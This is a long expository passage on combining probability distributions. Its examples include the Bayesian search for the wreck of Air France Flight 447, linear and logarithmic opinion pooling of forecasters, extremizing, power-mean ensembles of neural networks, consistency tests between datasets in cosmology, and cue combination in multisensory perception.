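Suppose each cell takes the same effort to search, and sonar has a 90% chance of finding the wreck if it is there. A planner using the mixture would search A, then B, then C, while one using the product would search B, then C, then A. A comes last under the product because the wreck could be there only if the bodies had drifted in a way that the currents make unlikely.

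Stone and colleagues do not give a recalculated map, so the effect on the actual search is uncertain. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) thinks that the drift distribution, limited to the circle, would have made "a pretty good prior" on its own, so multiplying by it would probably have helped. The oceanographers' rectangle lies in a part of the circle where this distribution has very little probability. The difference arose because Stone's team used the oceanographers' preferred estimate of the currents but allowed for much larger errors.

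### Beacon failure and location together

The hydrophones had passed over much of the area near the last known position without detecting a beacon, which greatly lowered the probability that the wreck was there. According to *In Search of AF 447* (Stone, 2011), records of earlier crashes made it look very unlikely that both beacons had failed, but the team had doubts, so they gave BEA a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map.

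With two maps, the planner has to decide how much to trust each. Stone and colleagues now think they should have calculated a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of beacon state and wreck location. Adding the probabilities for all beacon states at each location would have given a single map.

The team's figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons were dead. As a simplified example, suppose that the hydrophones passed once over each point in an area that had a 70% chance of containing the wreck, and that sonar later searched everywhere else without success.

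| Stage | Covered, both dead | Covered, one or both working | Elsewhere, both dead | Elsewhere, one or both working | Total for both dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 11% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| After hydrophones hear nothing | 24% | 11% | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| After sonar finds nothing elsewhere | 59% | 26% | 3% | 13% | 61% |

The unsuccessful sonar search raises the probability that the beacons failed from 35% to 61%, even though sonar does not rely on the beacons. If the wreck is not in the area the sonar searched, it is probably where the hydrophones passed, and they most likely detected no signal there because the beacons had failed.

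In this example, the joint calculation gives the same location probabilities as the team's detection figure of 0.77, which already averages over whether the beacons survived. The joint calculation also gives a probability that the beacons failed, and so a weight for the second map. The location probabilities differ only when the hydrophones pass a point more than once. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying by 0.23 for each path within range, which gives 0.05 for two passes. But a dead beacon is silent on both passes, so the chance of hearing nothing is about 0.17.

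The wreck seems to have been in such a place. The BEA estimates that the hydrophones came within about 2,350 metres of the recovered beacon on 22 June 2009 and 2,000 metres the next day. Given their height above the seabed, they were horizontally within the 1,730 metres that the team used on both days. If the calculation followed the published description, it reduced the weight of the true location about three times too much.

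Whether the beacons failed is not quite settled. Searchers recovered only one, and Stone and colleagues report that it gave no signal when BEA connected a charged battery. They conclude that the crash had disabled both beacons. BEA considers the examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash.

### A formula that joins the two rules

Both corrections follow from one formula. If H₁ to Hₙ are rival hypotheses and x is the unknown quantity,

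p(x | data) = Σ P(Hᵢ | data) × p(x | Hᵢ, data)

The two factors in each term are

p(x | Hᵢ, data) ∝ p(x | Hᵢ) × p(data | x, Hᵢ)

P(Hᵢ | data) ∝ P(Hᵢ) × p(data | Hᵢ)

Here p(data | Hᵢ) is the average of p(data | x, Hᵢ) over x, weighted by the probability of x under Hᵢ. Evidence multiplies the distribution within each hypothesis and also changes the hypotheses' weights. With one hypothesis, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, and with no data it reduces to a plain mixture.

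The formula can also account for doubts about the drift calculation. Simply multiplying by the drift result assumes that the calculation is sound, but the team had given it a low weight because they were unsure of the currents. In the three-cell example, one hypothesis is that the drift calculation is sound, and the other is that it is worthless, with a likelihood of 1/3 in every cell. The probability that it is sound starts at 30% in this example.

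The cells have the product's probabilities, (0.17, 0.43, 0.40), if the drift calculation is sound, and keep those of the equal mixture, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), if it is worthless. The weights on these two cases also change, because the drift result conflicts with the rest of the evidence. The result has a probability of 0.175 if the calculation is sound and 0.333 if it is worthless. The first figure comes from multiplying the first two rows of the cell table together, cell by cell, and adding the products. The probability that the calculation is sound therefore falls from 30% to 18%, and the cells end up at about (0.52, 0.32, 0.16).

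A is again the best cell to search first, by a wider margin than under the original mixture. B overtakes it only if the prior probability that the drift calculation is sound exceeds about 69%. Deciding where to search therefore requires judging how far to trust the drift result, as well as recognising it as evidence.

*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, a conference paper about the same work, describes a different way of handling the failed aircraft search. The team updated the map for the failure, then mixed it with the equal mixture of the uniform and accident distributions, giving the updated map a weight of 0.3 because they distrusted the currents. But finding nothing for almost six days is evidence against the assumptions behind the update. If those assumptions gave a 20% chance of finding nothing, their probability should have fallen from 30% to about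 8%. The later formula, 0.7 + 0.3 × q(n), makes this adjustment automatically.

### How much one discovery proves

The discovery supports the team's prior, but not very strongly. At 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, the accident distribution is about nine times as dense as the uniform distribution. The whole prior was therefore at least 3.5 times as dense there as the uniform distribution, and somewhat more if the drift distribution contributed. Someone who had thought the prior and the uniform distribution equally good should afterwards give the prior a probability of about 78%, or a little more.

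A simpler plan could also have found the wreck. In November 2010, after reconsidering the currents of the first two days, Ollitrault and colleagues identified a circle of 20 nautical miles around the last known position as a potential target. Before the search, FlightGlobal reported that it would concentrate on the same circle. BEA searched outward from the centre, skipping areas that sonar had already covered, and describes Metron's study as reinforcing its own review of the earlier searches.

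In *Discussion*, a commentary published with the team's paper, Welsh (2014) argues that the beliefs that went into the analysis may have mattered more than the technique. If the team had assumed that the hydrophone search ruled out the area it covered, the same mathematics would have directed searchers away from the wreck. Welsh credits the users "rather than simply the tool". Stone agrees that the method needs care, but replies that the search required subjective judgements and that classical statistics has no framework for including them.

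Welsh also notes that an analysis accounts only for the uncertainties people include in it, and asks whether the team allowed for uncertainty in the scenario weights. For a single wreck, that uncertainty makes no difference. If someone finds weights of 0.2 and 0.5 equally plausible for a scenario, its probability is their average, 0.35. Uncertainty matters more in Welsh's other example, a number that controls how quickly the simulated currents change, because allowing for it would have changed the shape of the drift distribution.

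Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to use a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. The wreck's position cannot show this, because a Bayesian analysis that accepted the oceanographers' error estimates would have favoured much the same rectangle, unless it also gave weight to the accident record. The discovery also does not show that mixing in the drift distribution was right, because the team found the wreck with a map that they now think they calculated wrongly.

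Better evidence would come from many searches. Stone says the US Coast Guard uses the same kind of program every day to look for people and boats lost at sea, and considers it one of its best. He does not report how often the program's maps gave high probability to the places where searchers found the people or boats.

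## Combining the forecasts of a panel

The analysts who mapped Flight 447 knew where each of their distributions came from, but members of a forecasting panel usually report only their conclusions. Suppose ten economists each give a distribution for next year's inflation. They have read mostly the same statistics, so multiplying their distributions would count those statistics up to ten times. The distributions aren't rival hypotheses either, because all ten economists may be partly right and each may know something the others don't. Combining neural networks trained on the same data raises the same difficulty.

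Statisticians had already written extensively about the problem when Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Much of that literature compares two formulas, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the linear pool as the usual choice.

### The linear and logarithmic pools

Let p₁ to pₙ be the members' distributions and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which sum to one. The two pools are

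linear: p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

logarithmic: p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

The full product, which Hill and Miller recommend for laboratory measurements, has the same form as the logarithmic pool, but every member's exponent is one, so the exponents sum to n. The two are easy to confuse because some writers on machine learning also call the logarithmic pool a product.

For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool has a simple form in terms of odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the n members' odds, which is the n-th root of their product. The full product method multiplies the odds in the same way but doesn't take the root.

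For normal distributions, the logarithmic pool averages the members' precisions, while the full product adds them. The table applies all three rules to sources A and B from the opening example. Their distributions centre on 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of 3 years.

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance by start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 2038 | 2.1 years | 0.2% |
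| Logarithmic pool | 2038 | 3.0 years | 2.3% |
| Linear pool | 2038 | 6.7 years | 25% |

The logarithmic pool is exactly as wide as A or B and, like the full product, does not widen when they disagree.

Both pools need weights. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of choosing them. In its example, four experts give distributions for the chance that a piece of equipment survives a test, with means from 70% to 95%, and nine out of ten units survive. Choosing the weights that make the pool as uninformative as possible gives one expert all the weight. Minimising the total distance between the pool and the experts' distributions gives the same expert 96%. Learning the weights from the data gives each expert between 23% and 26%. The first two pools assign the observed result probabilities of 21.1%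 and 22.3%, the pool with learned weights 25.5%, and a pool with equal weights 25.4%. Equal weights were hard to improve on because ten trials are too few to show which expert is best.

### Two forecasters at 80%

Suppose two forecasters start by giving an event a probability of 50%, and each then finds evidence that raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Both pools give 80%, while the full product gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

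If the forecasters found separate, conditionally independent evidence, 94% is correct, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four. If they read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer is 80%. Multiplying the opinions of five forecasters who all read that report would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

Most panels fall somewhere between these cases. If each forecaster's evidence is a signal with normal errors that have a correlation of 0.5, the reasoning behind the correlation formula for climate evidence gives odds of about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

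*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reviews the supra-Bayesian approach, which handles all these cases. The decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and applies Bayes' rule to them. In the example, the decision maker asks how much more probable it is that both forecasters would report 80% if the event will happen than if it won't. The ratio is 16 if their evidence is independent and 4 if it is the same. This approach is harder to use than the pools, which need only the opinions and the weights, because it requires a model of how the experts' errors are related. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that is fairly easy to use when the errors are normally distributed.

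### Agreement, zeros and grouping

If every member reports the same distribution, both pools return it, while the full product is usually narrower. Dietrich and List argue that the choice of method should therefore depend on whether the members share their information. If they do, their agreement adds nothing, and a logarithmic pool is suitable. They consider multiplying better when members hold private information, because the group's forecast should then be free to differ from the one every member reports.

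If one member gives an outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others think and however small that member's weight, provided it is positive. The linear pool only reduces the outcome's probability. A single careless member can therefore make the logarithmic pool rule out a possible outcome, but this behavior is useful if the zero reflects knowledge. Suppose Alice has seen how a coin landed and Bob, who has not, gives each side 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives 75% for the side that Alice saw, while the logarithmic pool gives 100%. Van Enk (2023), in *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition*, requires that pooling leave no more uncertainty on average than the better-informed expert had alone, a requirement that simple averaging fails.

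The linear pool is more consistent than the logarithmic pool or the full product when outcomes are grouped. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes two people who each give no rain a 50% chance. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. The linear pool gives no rain 50% whether they pool all three outcomes or only "rain" and "no rain". The logarithmic pool gives 50% with two outcomes but about 51.5% with three, because their disagreement about the type of rain reduces the pooled probability of both types. The full product gives 69% with three outcomes.

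The effect can be larger for dates. By the start of 2032, source A gives the event a 50% chance and source B gives it 0.003%. Logarithmically pooling those two probabilities gives 0.6%, but pooling the whole distributions gives 2.3%. Anyone who uses a logarithmic pool therefore has to say which outcomes they pooled. The full product also depends on the scale. Multiplying densities for the number of years until an event gives a different answer from multiplying densities for the logarithm of that number. The logarithmic pool doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does the product divided by the extra copies of a shared prior.

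### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Both then learn a test result that they agree is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The panel could pool the two forecasts and then update the pooled forecast, or it could let each forecaster update first and then pool.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
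|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 80% | 72% |
| Logarithmic pool | 80% | 80% |
| Full product | 80% | 94% |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the panel updates on the test result before or after pooling its forecasts, a property known as external Bayesianity. The test result multiplies each forecaster's odds by four, and because the weights sum to one, it also multiplies the pooled odds by four. The full product counts the test result twice if the forecasters update before multiplying.

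Elkin and Pettigrew count every multiplicative rule, including the full product, as externally Bayesian because they define the property for evidence that rules out some outcomes with certainty. Such evidence multiplies the probability of each remaining outcome by one and that of each excluded outcome by zero, so using it twice has the same effect as using it once. The test in the example only makes one outcome more probable, so using it twice changes the result.

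External Bayesianity may not always be desirable. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses and pool their opinions about whether a horse called Sugar will win today. They then learn that Sugar won yesterday, which Daniel had thought very likely and Fang very unlikely. Daniel now has the better record, so the panel should give him more weight.

The linear pool can meet this requirement if its weights change when the evidence comes in. Suppose that the test in the table gives this result 80% of the time if the event is going to happen and 20% of the time if it isn't. The forecaster at 80% then gave this result a probability of 68%, and the forecaster at 20% gave it 32%. If these become their new weights, the linear pool after updating is 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50%, which is 80%. Bayes' rule reweights a mixture of rival hypotheses in the same way.

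No pool with fixed weights has all the attractive properties. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem that only linear pools both keep any probability the members all agree on and make the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. By another theorem, a linear pool with fixed weights always agrees with Bayesian updating only if one member has all the weight.

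### When agreement should raise confidence

Both pools give 80% when two forecasters agree on 80%. Easwaran and colleagues argued in 2016 that agreement can justify more confidence than any member of the panel has. In a case they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague also thinks the dose is probably right. Easwaran and colleagues favour the full product, which they call upco and which gives 99.9% in this case.

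That figure holds only if the doctors reasoned separately and started from 50%. If both relied on the same faulty reference book, the colleague's opinion adds little. And if 97% of such prescriptions are right, a doctor who reports 97% may have learned nothing about this patient, as with Dietrich's jurors. The case shows that the answer can lie outside the range of the opinions, but it doesn't establish how far outside.

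Agreement can even justify more confidence than multiplying gives. In an example from an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about pooling, a jack, a queen and a king are dealt one each to players A, B and C, and the king wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that C will win. Neither of them can have the king, so C is certain to win. Both pools and upco give 50%. Dietrich's formula, which starts from the correct prior of one in three, gives 67%. This is too low because the two reports are not conditionally independent. If C does not have the king, A or B must have it, so they could not both report 50%.

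Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) offer a different argument for upco in *Jeffrey Pooling*. They consider someone who consults several people in turn and revises an opinion after each, and show that upco makes the order irrelevant. In their example, someone who gives an event 40% hears from a columnist who gives it 80%, and averaging the two gives 60%. If a further columnist says 20%, averaging again gives 40%. Hearing the columnists in the opposite order gives 55%. Upco gives 40% in both orders. (A running average that gives each new opinion a smaller weight would also solve the problem in this simple case.)

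Elkin and Pettigrew, however, argue for linear pooling. If a group's probabilities are not a linear pool of the members' probabilities, there is always an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, if the two doctors publish 99.9%, both expect 97% to be more accurate, judging by their original opinions. This is a good reason to use a linear pool for a summary that all the members can accept, but it doesn't justify a doctor ignoring the evidence that a colleague's agreement provides. Elkin and Pettigrew limit their argument accordingly.

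### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, 80% of the events given a probability of 80% happen. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. The pool is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are generally too close to the overall frequency of the events.

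To see why, suppose the forecasters who start from 50% have independent pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster then always reports 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. The table gives the results over many events.

| Reports | Share of cases | Linear pool | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
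| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

For yes-or-no events, a short calculation shows that this is general. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let L = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ be the linear pool of two calibrated forecasts. Because each forecast is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance. It follows that

Cov(Y, L) = Var(L) + w₁w₂ Var(P₁ − P₂)

If L were calibrated, its covariance with Y would also equal its variance, and the last term would be zero. That term is positive whenever the forecasts differ, so L is then not calibrated, and outcomes vary more strongly with the pool than its probabilities imply. In the table, the pool's probability is 30 percentage points from 50%, while the event's frequency is 44 points from 50%.

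The logarithmic pool gives the same probabilities as the linear pool in this example, so it is just as underconfident. The proof also assumes that the members are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging may improve calibration by cancelling some of their errors.

The usual correction is to extremize the pool, pushing its probability towards 0 or 1 by raising the odds to a power a > 1. An exponent of 2 corrects the table exactly, since it turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. For n members with equal weights, extremizing the logarithmic pool with a = n gives the full product. Exponents between 1 and n give results between the logarithmic pool and the full product, and the best exponent depends on how much evidence the members share.

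Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction if the prior is not 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from 10% and independent evidence moves each of them to 20%. Their combined probability should be 36%, but extremizing 20% with an exponent of 2 gives 6%. The push should be away from the prior:

combined odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)^a

### Results from forecasting questions

Satopää and colleagues tested several pools in 2014 on the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the average probability and the median, and its extremized version, which raises that mean to a power, did best. But they chose the exponent using the same data, so the result does not show how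 well an exponent chosen in advance would have worked.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum used this study to recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default, and argued that averaging probabilities ignores information in extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 5% in both cases, but the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

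One commenter tested the recommendation on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives Brier scores and log losses, with and without extra weight on recent forecasts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, recent forecasts favoured |
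|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Same, extremized with a = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the ordinary average in every column, but giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more. The ordinary average with this weighting did better than the geometric mean without it.

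The evidence for extremizing was weaker. An exponent of 2.5 made the log loss worse, while 1.5 gave the best results in a later test on recent questions. The first commenter objected that a well-chosen exponent will nearly always look good in hindsight. By one measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. Over the most recent 200 questions, extremized forecasts did about as well as the ordinary geometric mean when he chose the exponent using the previous 100 questions. He also suggested that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's forecasts. This fits the example of the two forecasters at 80%, because people who copy from one another have less independent evidence to combine.

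Other participants gave cases where the average works better. Suppose someone can choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the average of the two probabilities, but about 5 using the geometric mean of their odds. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the gamble is worth taking. The post's author agreed that averaging is correct when forecasts come from mutually exclusive assumptions, but defended the geometric mean for forecasts that already take everything into account.

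The result also depends on which quantity people average. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of closing at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging the rates gives 5.05%, for an expected life of about 20 years. But the experts' figures imply expected lives of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the rates goes wrong because it treats 5.05% as permanent. In a mixture of the experts' full distributions, each year of survival shifts weight towards the lower rate, and after 50 years the annual chance of closing is only about 0.15%.

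### A guarantee for a family of pools

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*. They consider power means, which include both pools with equal weights. For k members, the power mean of order r is

M(x) = [(p₁(x)^r + … + pₖ(x)^r) / k]^(1/r)

Dividing M by Z, the total area under it, gives the pooled distribution. An order of r = 1 gives the linear pool. As r approaches zero, M approaches the geometric mean of the members' densities, which gives the logarithmic pool. At each value, M approaches the highest of the members' densities when r is very large and positive, and the lowest when r is very large and negative.

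They proved that for every order from 0 to 1, the pool's log score is at least the average of its members' log scores, whatever the outcome. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability or density it gave to what happened.

The proof uses the fact that power means increase with r. For r ≥ 0, M(x) is therefore at least the geometric mean of the members' densities, whose logarithm is the members' average log score. For r ≤ 1, M(x) is at most the arithmetic mean, which has a total area of one, so Z is at most one and dividing by it never lowers the density.

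The logarithmic pool's log score exceeds the members' average log score by −log Z whatever the outcome, where Z is the pool's normalizing constant. If two equally weighted members give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, the pool gives it 25% and beats their average score by 0.11 whether or not the event happens.

If the exponent is outside the range from 0 to 1, the pool can have a worse log score than its members' average. Suppose one image classifier gives the correct label 90% and the only alternative 10%, while another gives them 1% and 99%. Taking the lower probability for each label and rescaling gives the correct label 9.1%. The members' average log score is equivalent to giving it 9.5%, the geometric mean of 90% and 1%, so the pool scores slightly worse. Taking the higher probability can do worse even when the members agree on the correct label's probability. Suppose both classifiers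 give the correct label 90%, but one gives two wrong labels 3% and 7% and the other gives them 7% and 3%. The highest values add up to 1.04, so rescaling reduces the correct label to 86.5%, below what both classifiers gave it.

The pool is being compared with the average member, so the best member can still score better than the pool. If one forecaster gives 90% to what happens and another gives 10%, both pools give 50%. The average of the two forecasters' log scores is the score a 30% forecast would earn, so the pools do better than that average but worse than the forecaster who gave 90%.

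Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the pools on groups of ten neural networks. The networks in each group had the same design and training data but different random starting values, and they received the data in different orders. They classified small photographs into 100 categories, skin lesions into seven diagnoses, and film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers repeated each test with five groups. In all three tasks, pools of every order from 0 to 1 had a better log score than the individual networks.

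The best order was between 1.2 and 1.6 for the photographs, between 0.3 and 0.5 for the skin lesions, and between 0.6 and 1 for the film reviews. The best order can therefore lie outside the range that the theorem shows to be safe. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool was always better. These networks had all learned from the same data, so the tests provide little evidence about a human panel whose members have private information.

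The guarantee does not cover the full product, which is not a power mean. For two members, the multiplicative rule in the paper takes the square root of the product, which makes it the logarithmic pool. If two forecasters each give an event 80% and it doesn't happen, each forecaster and both pools gave the actual outcome 20%. The full product gave it 6%, so its log score is −2.8, compared with −1.6 for each forecaster.

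## How to tell which rule applies

In the table below, a distribution is "sound" if the method behind it works and its stated uncertainty is right.

| Case | What each distribution was | Could all be sound at once? | What they shared | Rule used | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | The cost of training if one anchor is true | No | Estimates of the brain's computation | Mix | Mix |
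| Top quark mass | A measurement | Yes | Two detectors | Multiply | Multiply, allowing for shared errors |
| Hubble constant | A measurement, one of them dependent on ΛCDM | Hardly, given the gap | Little | None; researchers report a conflict | Multiply, allowing for a fault in either |
| Climate sensitivity | Evidence of one kind | Yes | A prior, used once, and a few errors | Multiply | Multiply, allowing for shared errors |
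| Climate models | The warming if one model is true | No | Parts of their design | Mix | Mix |
| Flight 447, accidents and uniform | The location if the flight ended in one way | No | The 40-mile limit | Mix | Mix |
| Flight 447, drift | Evidence from the bodies | Yes, with either scenario | The 40-mile limit | Mix | Multiply, allowing for doubt about the currents |
| Forecasting panel | A person's conclusion | Partly | Much of their reading | Linear or logarithmic pool | Depends on how much they share |

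The size of the disagreement does not determine which rule applies. Mixing is right for the accident and uniform distributions for Flight 447, even though they overlap everywhere in the search circle. The two estimates of the Hubble constant barely overlap, but both are evidence about one expansion rate if ΛCDM holds.

Only the drift distribution clearly got the wrong rule, because Stone and colleagues put a piece of evidence on their list of scenarios.

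### Five questions, in order

1. Do the estimates concern the same quantity under the same definition? If they don't, convert them to one definition or keep them apart. Hill designed his method for experiments that measure one quantity but may differ "even in underlying theory". A difference in theory can also mean that two experiments measure different things, which is a possible explanation for the two Hubble values.

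2. Does each distribution report evidence, or say what follows if a hypothesis is true? Multiply evidence and mix hypotheses. To tell them apart, suppose that one of the other accounts is true and ask whether the distribution still matters. The drift result for Flight 447 matters under every scenario. If the Long Horizon anchor is true, the Short Horizon anchor's distribution no longer matters.

3. Could all the distributions be sound at once? Separate pieces of evidence usually can. But two analyses of the same data may rest on contradictory assumptions, like the 2020 climate assessment and its critic's reanalysis, and then mixing is right even though both use evidence. If there are rival hypotheses and also evidence that bears on all of them, multiply within each hypothesis and mix across them, using the formula from the search for Flight 447.

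4. Do the distributions share data, a prior or an assumption? Count shared data once and divide out extra copies of a shared prior. If the errors are correlated, discount for the overlap. For sources A and B in the opening example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation of the combined date from 2.1 to 2.6 years. If a shared assumption could be false, treat its truth and its falsity as rival hypotheses, because all the estimates could fail together.

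5. Is the disagreement larger than the stated errors allow? If it is, allow for faulty inputs or rebuild the model so that the estimates can have different targets. *Combining cosmological datasets* illustrates the danger of ignoring a conflict, using simulated data from two different straight lines. The standard combination peaks between the two true pairs of slope and intercept, and it excludes both with high confidence. A more flexible analysis gives two peaks, each close to one of the true pairs.

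### Whether two estimates share a target

The last question has a quantitative form. Marshall, Rajguru and Slosar, in *Bayesian evidence as a tool for comparing datasets*, compare the hypothesis that one set of parameters generated all the data with the hypothesis that each data set has its own. They calculate

R = P(data | one set of parameters) / P(data | separate sets)

The posterior odds of a shared set are R times the prior odds. If R is 0.1, a researcher should combine the data only if willing to bet at ten to one that the data contain no significant systematic errors.

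The estimates from sources A and B are centred on 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. If both sources estimate the same date with independent errors, the gap between their estimates has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9) = 4.2 years. The actual gap of 12 years is 2.8 times that.

Now suppose that each source tracks its own date, perhaps because their authors define the event differently. Suppose also that the two dates come independently from one normal distribution with a standard deviation τ of 8 years. The gap D then includes the difference between the true dates as well as the errors:

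variance of D with one date = 9 + 9 = 18

variance of D with separate dates = 9 + 9 + 2τ² = 146

The mean of D is zero in both cases. At a gap of 12 years, the density is 0.0017 per year if there is one shared date and 0.020 if the dates are separate, so the gap is about 12 times more probable with separate dates. A 50% prior probability of a shared date therefore falls to 1/(1 + 11.7), or about 8%, and a 90% prior falls to about 43%.

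This calculation uses only the difference between the estimates, so its result doesn't depend on where the distribution of true dates is centred. A fuller calculation would also use the midpoint of the estimates. If the distribution is centred on 2038, this lowers the probability of a shared date from 8% to 6%.

The choice of 8 years matters more. The next table starts from even odds each time.

| τ, in years | How many times more probable the gap is with separate dates | Probability of a shared date |
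|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 11% |
| 8 | 11.7 | 8% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 10% |
| 32 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |

A τ of 8 years is almost the least favorable value for a shared date, and from even odds no choice of τ brings the probability of a shared date below about 8%. If τ is small, separate dates would be nearly the same, so the two hypotheses predict similar gaps. If τ is above about 160 years, separate dates would usually be many decades apart, so the 12-year gap favors a shared date even though it is 2.8 standard deviations wide.

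The same problem arises in cosmology, where *Interpreting Internal Consistency of DES Measurements* (2020) warns that a wide prior can make data sets look consistent when they are in tension. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018) describes a working threshold of log₁₀ R > −1 for combining data, meaning that separate parameters must be less than ten times better supported than shared ones. Sources A and B would fail this test with a τ of 8 years and pass it with a τ of 4.

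Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, think the dependence on the prior is correct, because agreement is more impressive if the estimates could have been far apart. But they propose treating data sets as in tension if any physically reasonable prior makes R significantly less than one. On this basis, they conclude that the survey's first-year data and Planck's are incompatible under ΛCDM, although the two were consistent in the survey's own analysis. For A and B, any τ from 4 to 32 years makes a shared date unlikely.

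They also propose a measure, called the suspiciousness, that removes the effect of the prior's width. For A and B, it gives a 0.5% chance of a gap this large if the date is shared. This method doesn't require choosing τ, but the 0.5% is not the probability that the date is shared.

Correlated errors would make the gap more surprising. Errors common to both sources cancel in the difference, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce its standard deviation from 4.2 years to 3. The gap would then be 4 standard deviations. The question about sharing therefore comes before the one about disagreement.

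When there are more than two estimates, they need a joint test. Marshall and colleagues point out that three data sets can agree in pairs but not all together, like three lines that cross to form a triangle. Their own three cosmological data sets passed both the pairwise and joint tests, although the weakest pair had an R of only about 1.3, which is well within the error of the calculation.

A large gap does not show whether the sources track different dates or one of them has understated its error. Marshall and colleagues note that telling new physics from systematic error requires additional information. For A and B, that information could come from how each source defines the event.

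If it is still unclear which source dates the event of interest, we can use the 8% as the weight on the product and put 46% on each source's own distribution. The chance of the event by the start of 2032 is then 23%, which is close to the equal mixture's 25% and far from the product's 0.2%.

### How people match a sight with a sound

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) found that a similar calculation describes how people locate sounds. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience attributes the voice and the moving mouth to one source. If a sight and a sound are far apart, people usually locate them separately.

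In the experiment, twenty students looked at a screen while listening through headphones. In each trial, they saw a pattern, heard a burst of noise, or both. Each stimulus lasted 35 milliseconds and could come from any of five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre. The students pressed buttons to report where they had seen the pattern and where they had heard the noise. The researchers discarded the data from one student, who could hardly locate the sounds.

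Körding and colleagues modelled an ideal observer who begins with a probability that the two signals share a source and updates it using the distance between them. The observer's estimate of the sound's position is

P(shared | signals) × fused estimate + P(separate | signals) × estimate from the sound alone

The observer gets the fused estimate by multiplying the two likelihoods and a prior that favours central positions. The estimate from the sound alone leaves out the visual likelihood. The observer therefore multiplies distributions within each hypothesis and averages the estimates across hypotheses.

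The model has four adjustable parameters: the visual error (2.1° on average across participants), the auditory error (9.2°), the spread of the prior over positions (12.3°) and the prior probability of a shared source (28%). With these values, if someone senses both signals at the centre, the probability of a shared source is about 39%. If they sense the sound 20° away from the pattern, it falls to about 14%. The fused estimate of the sound's position would then be 1° from the centre, the estimate from the sound alone 13°, and their probability-weighted average about 11°.

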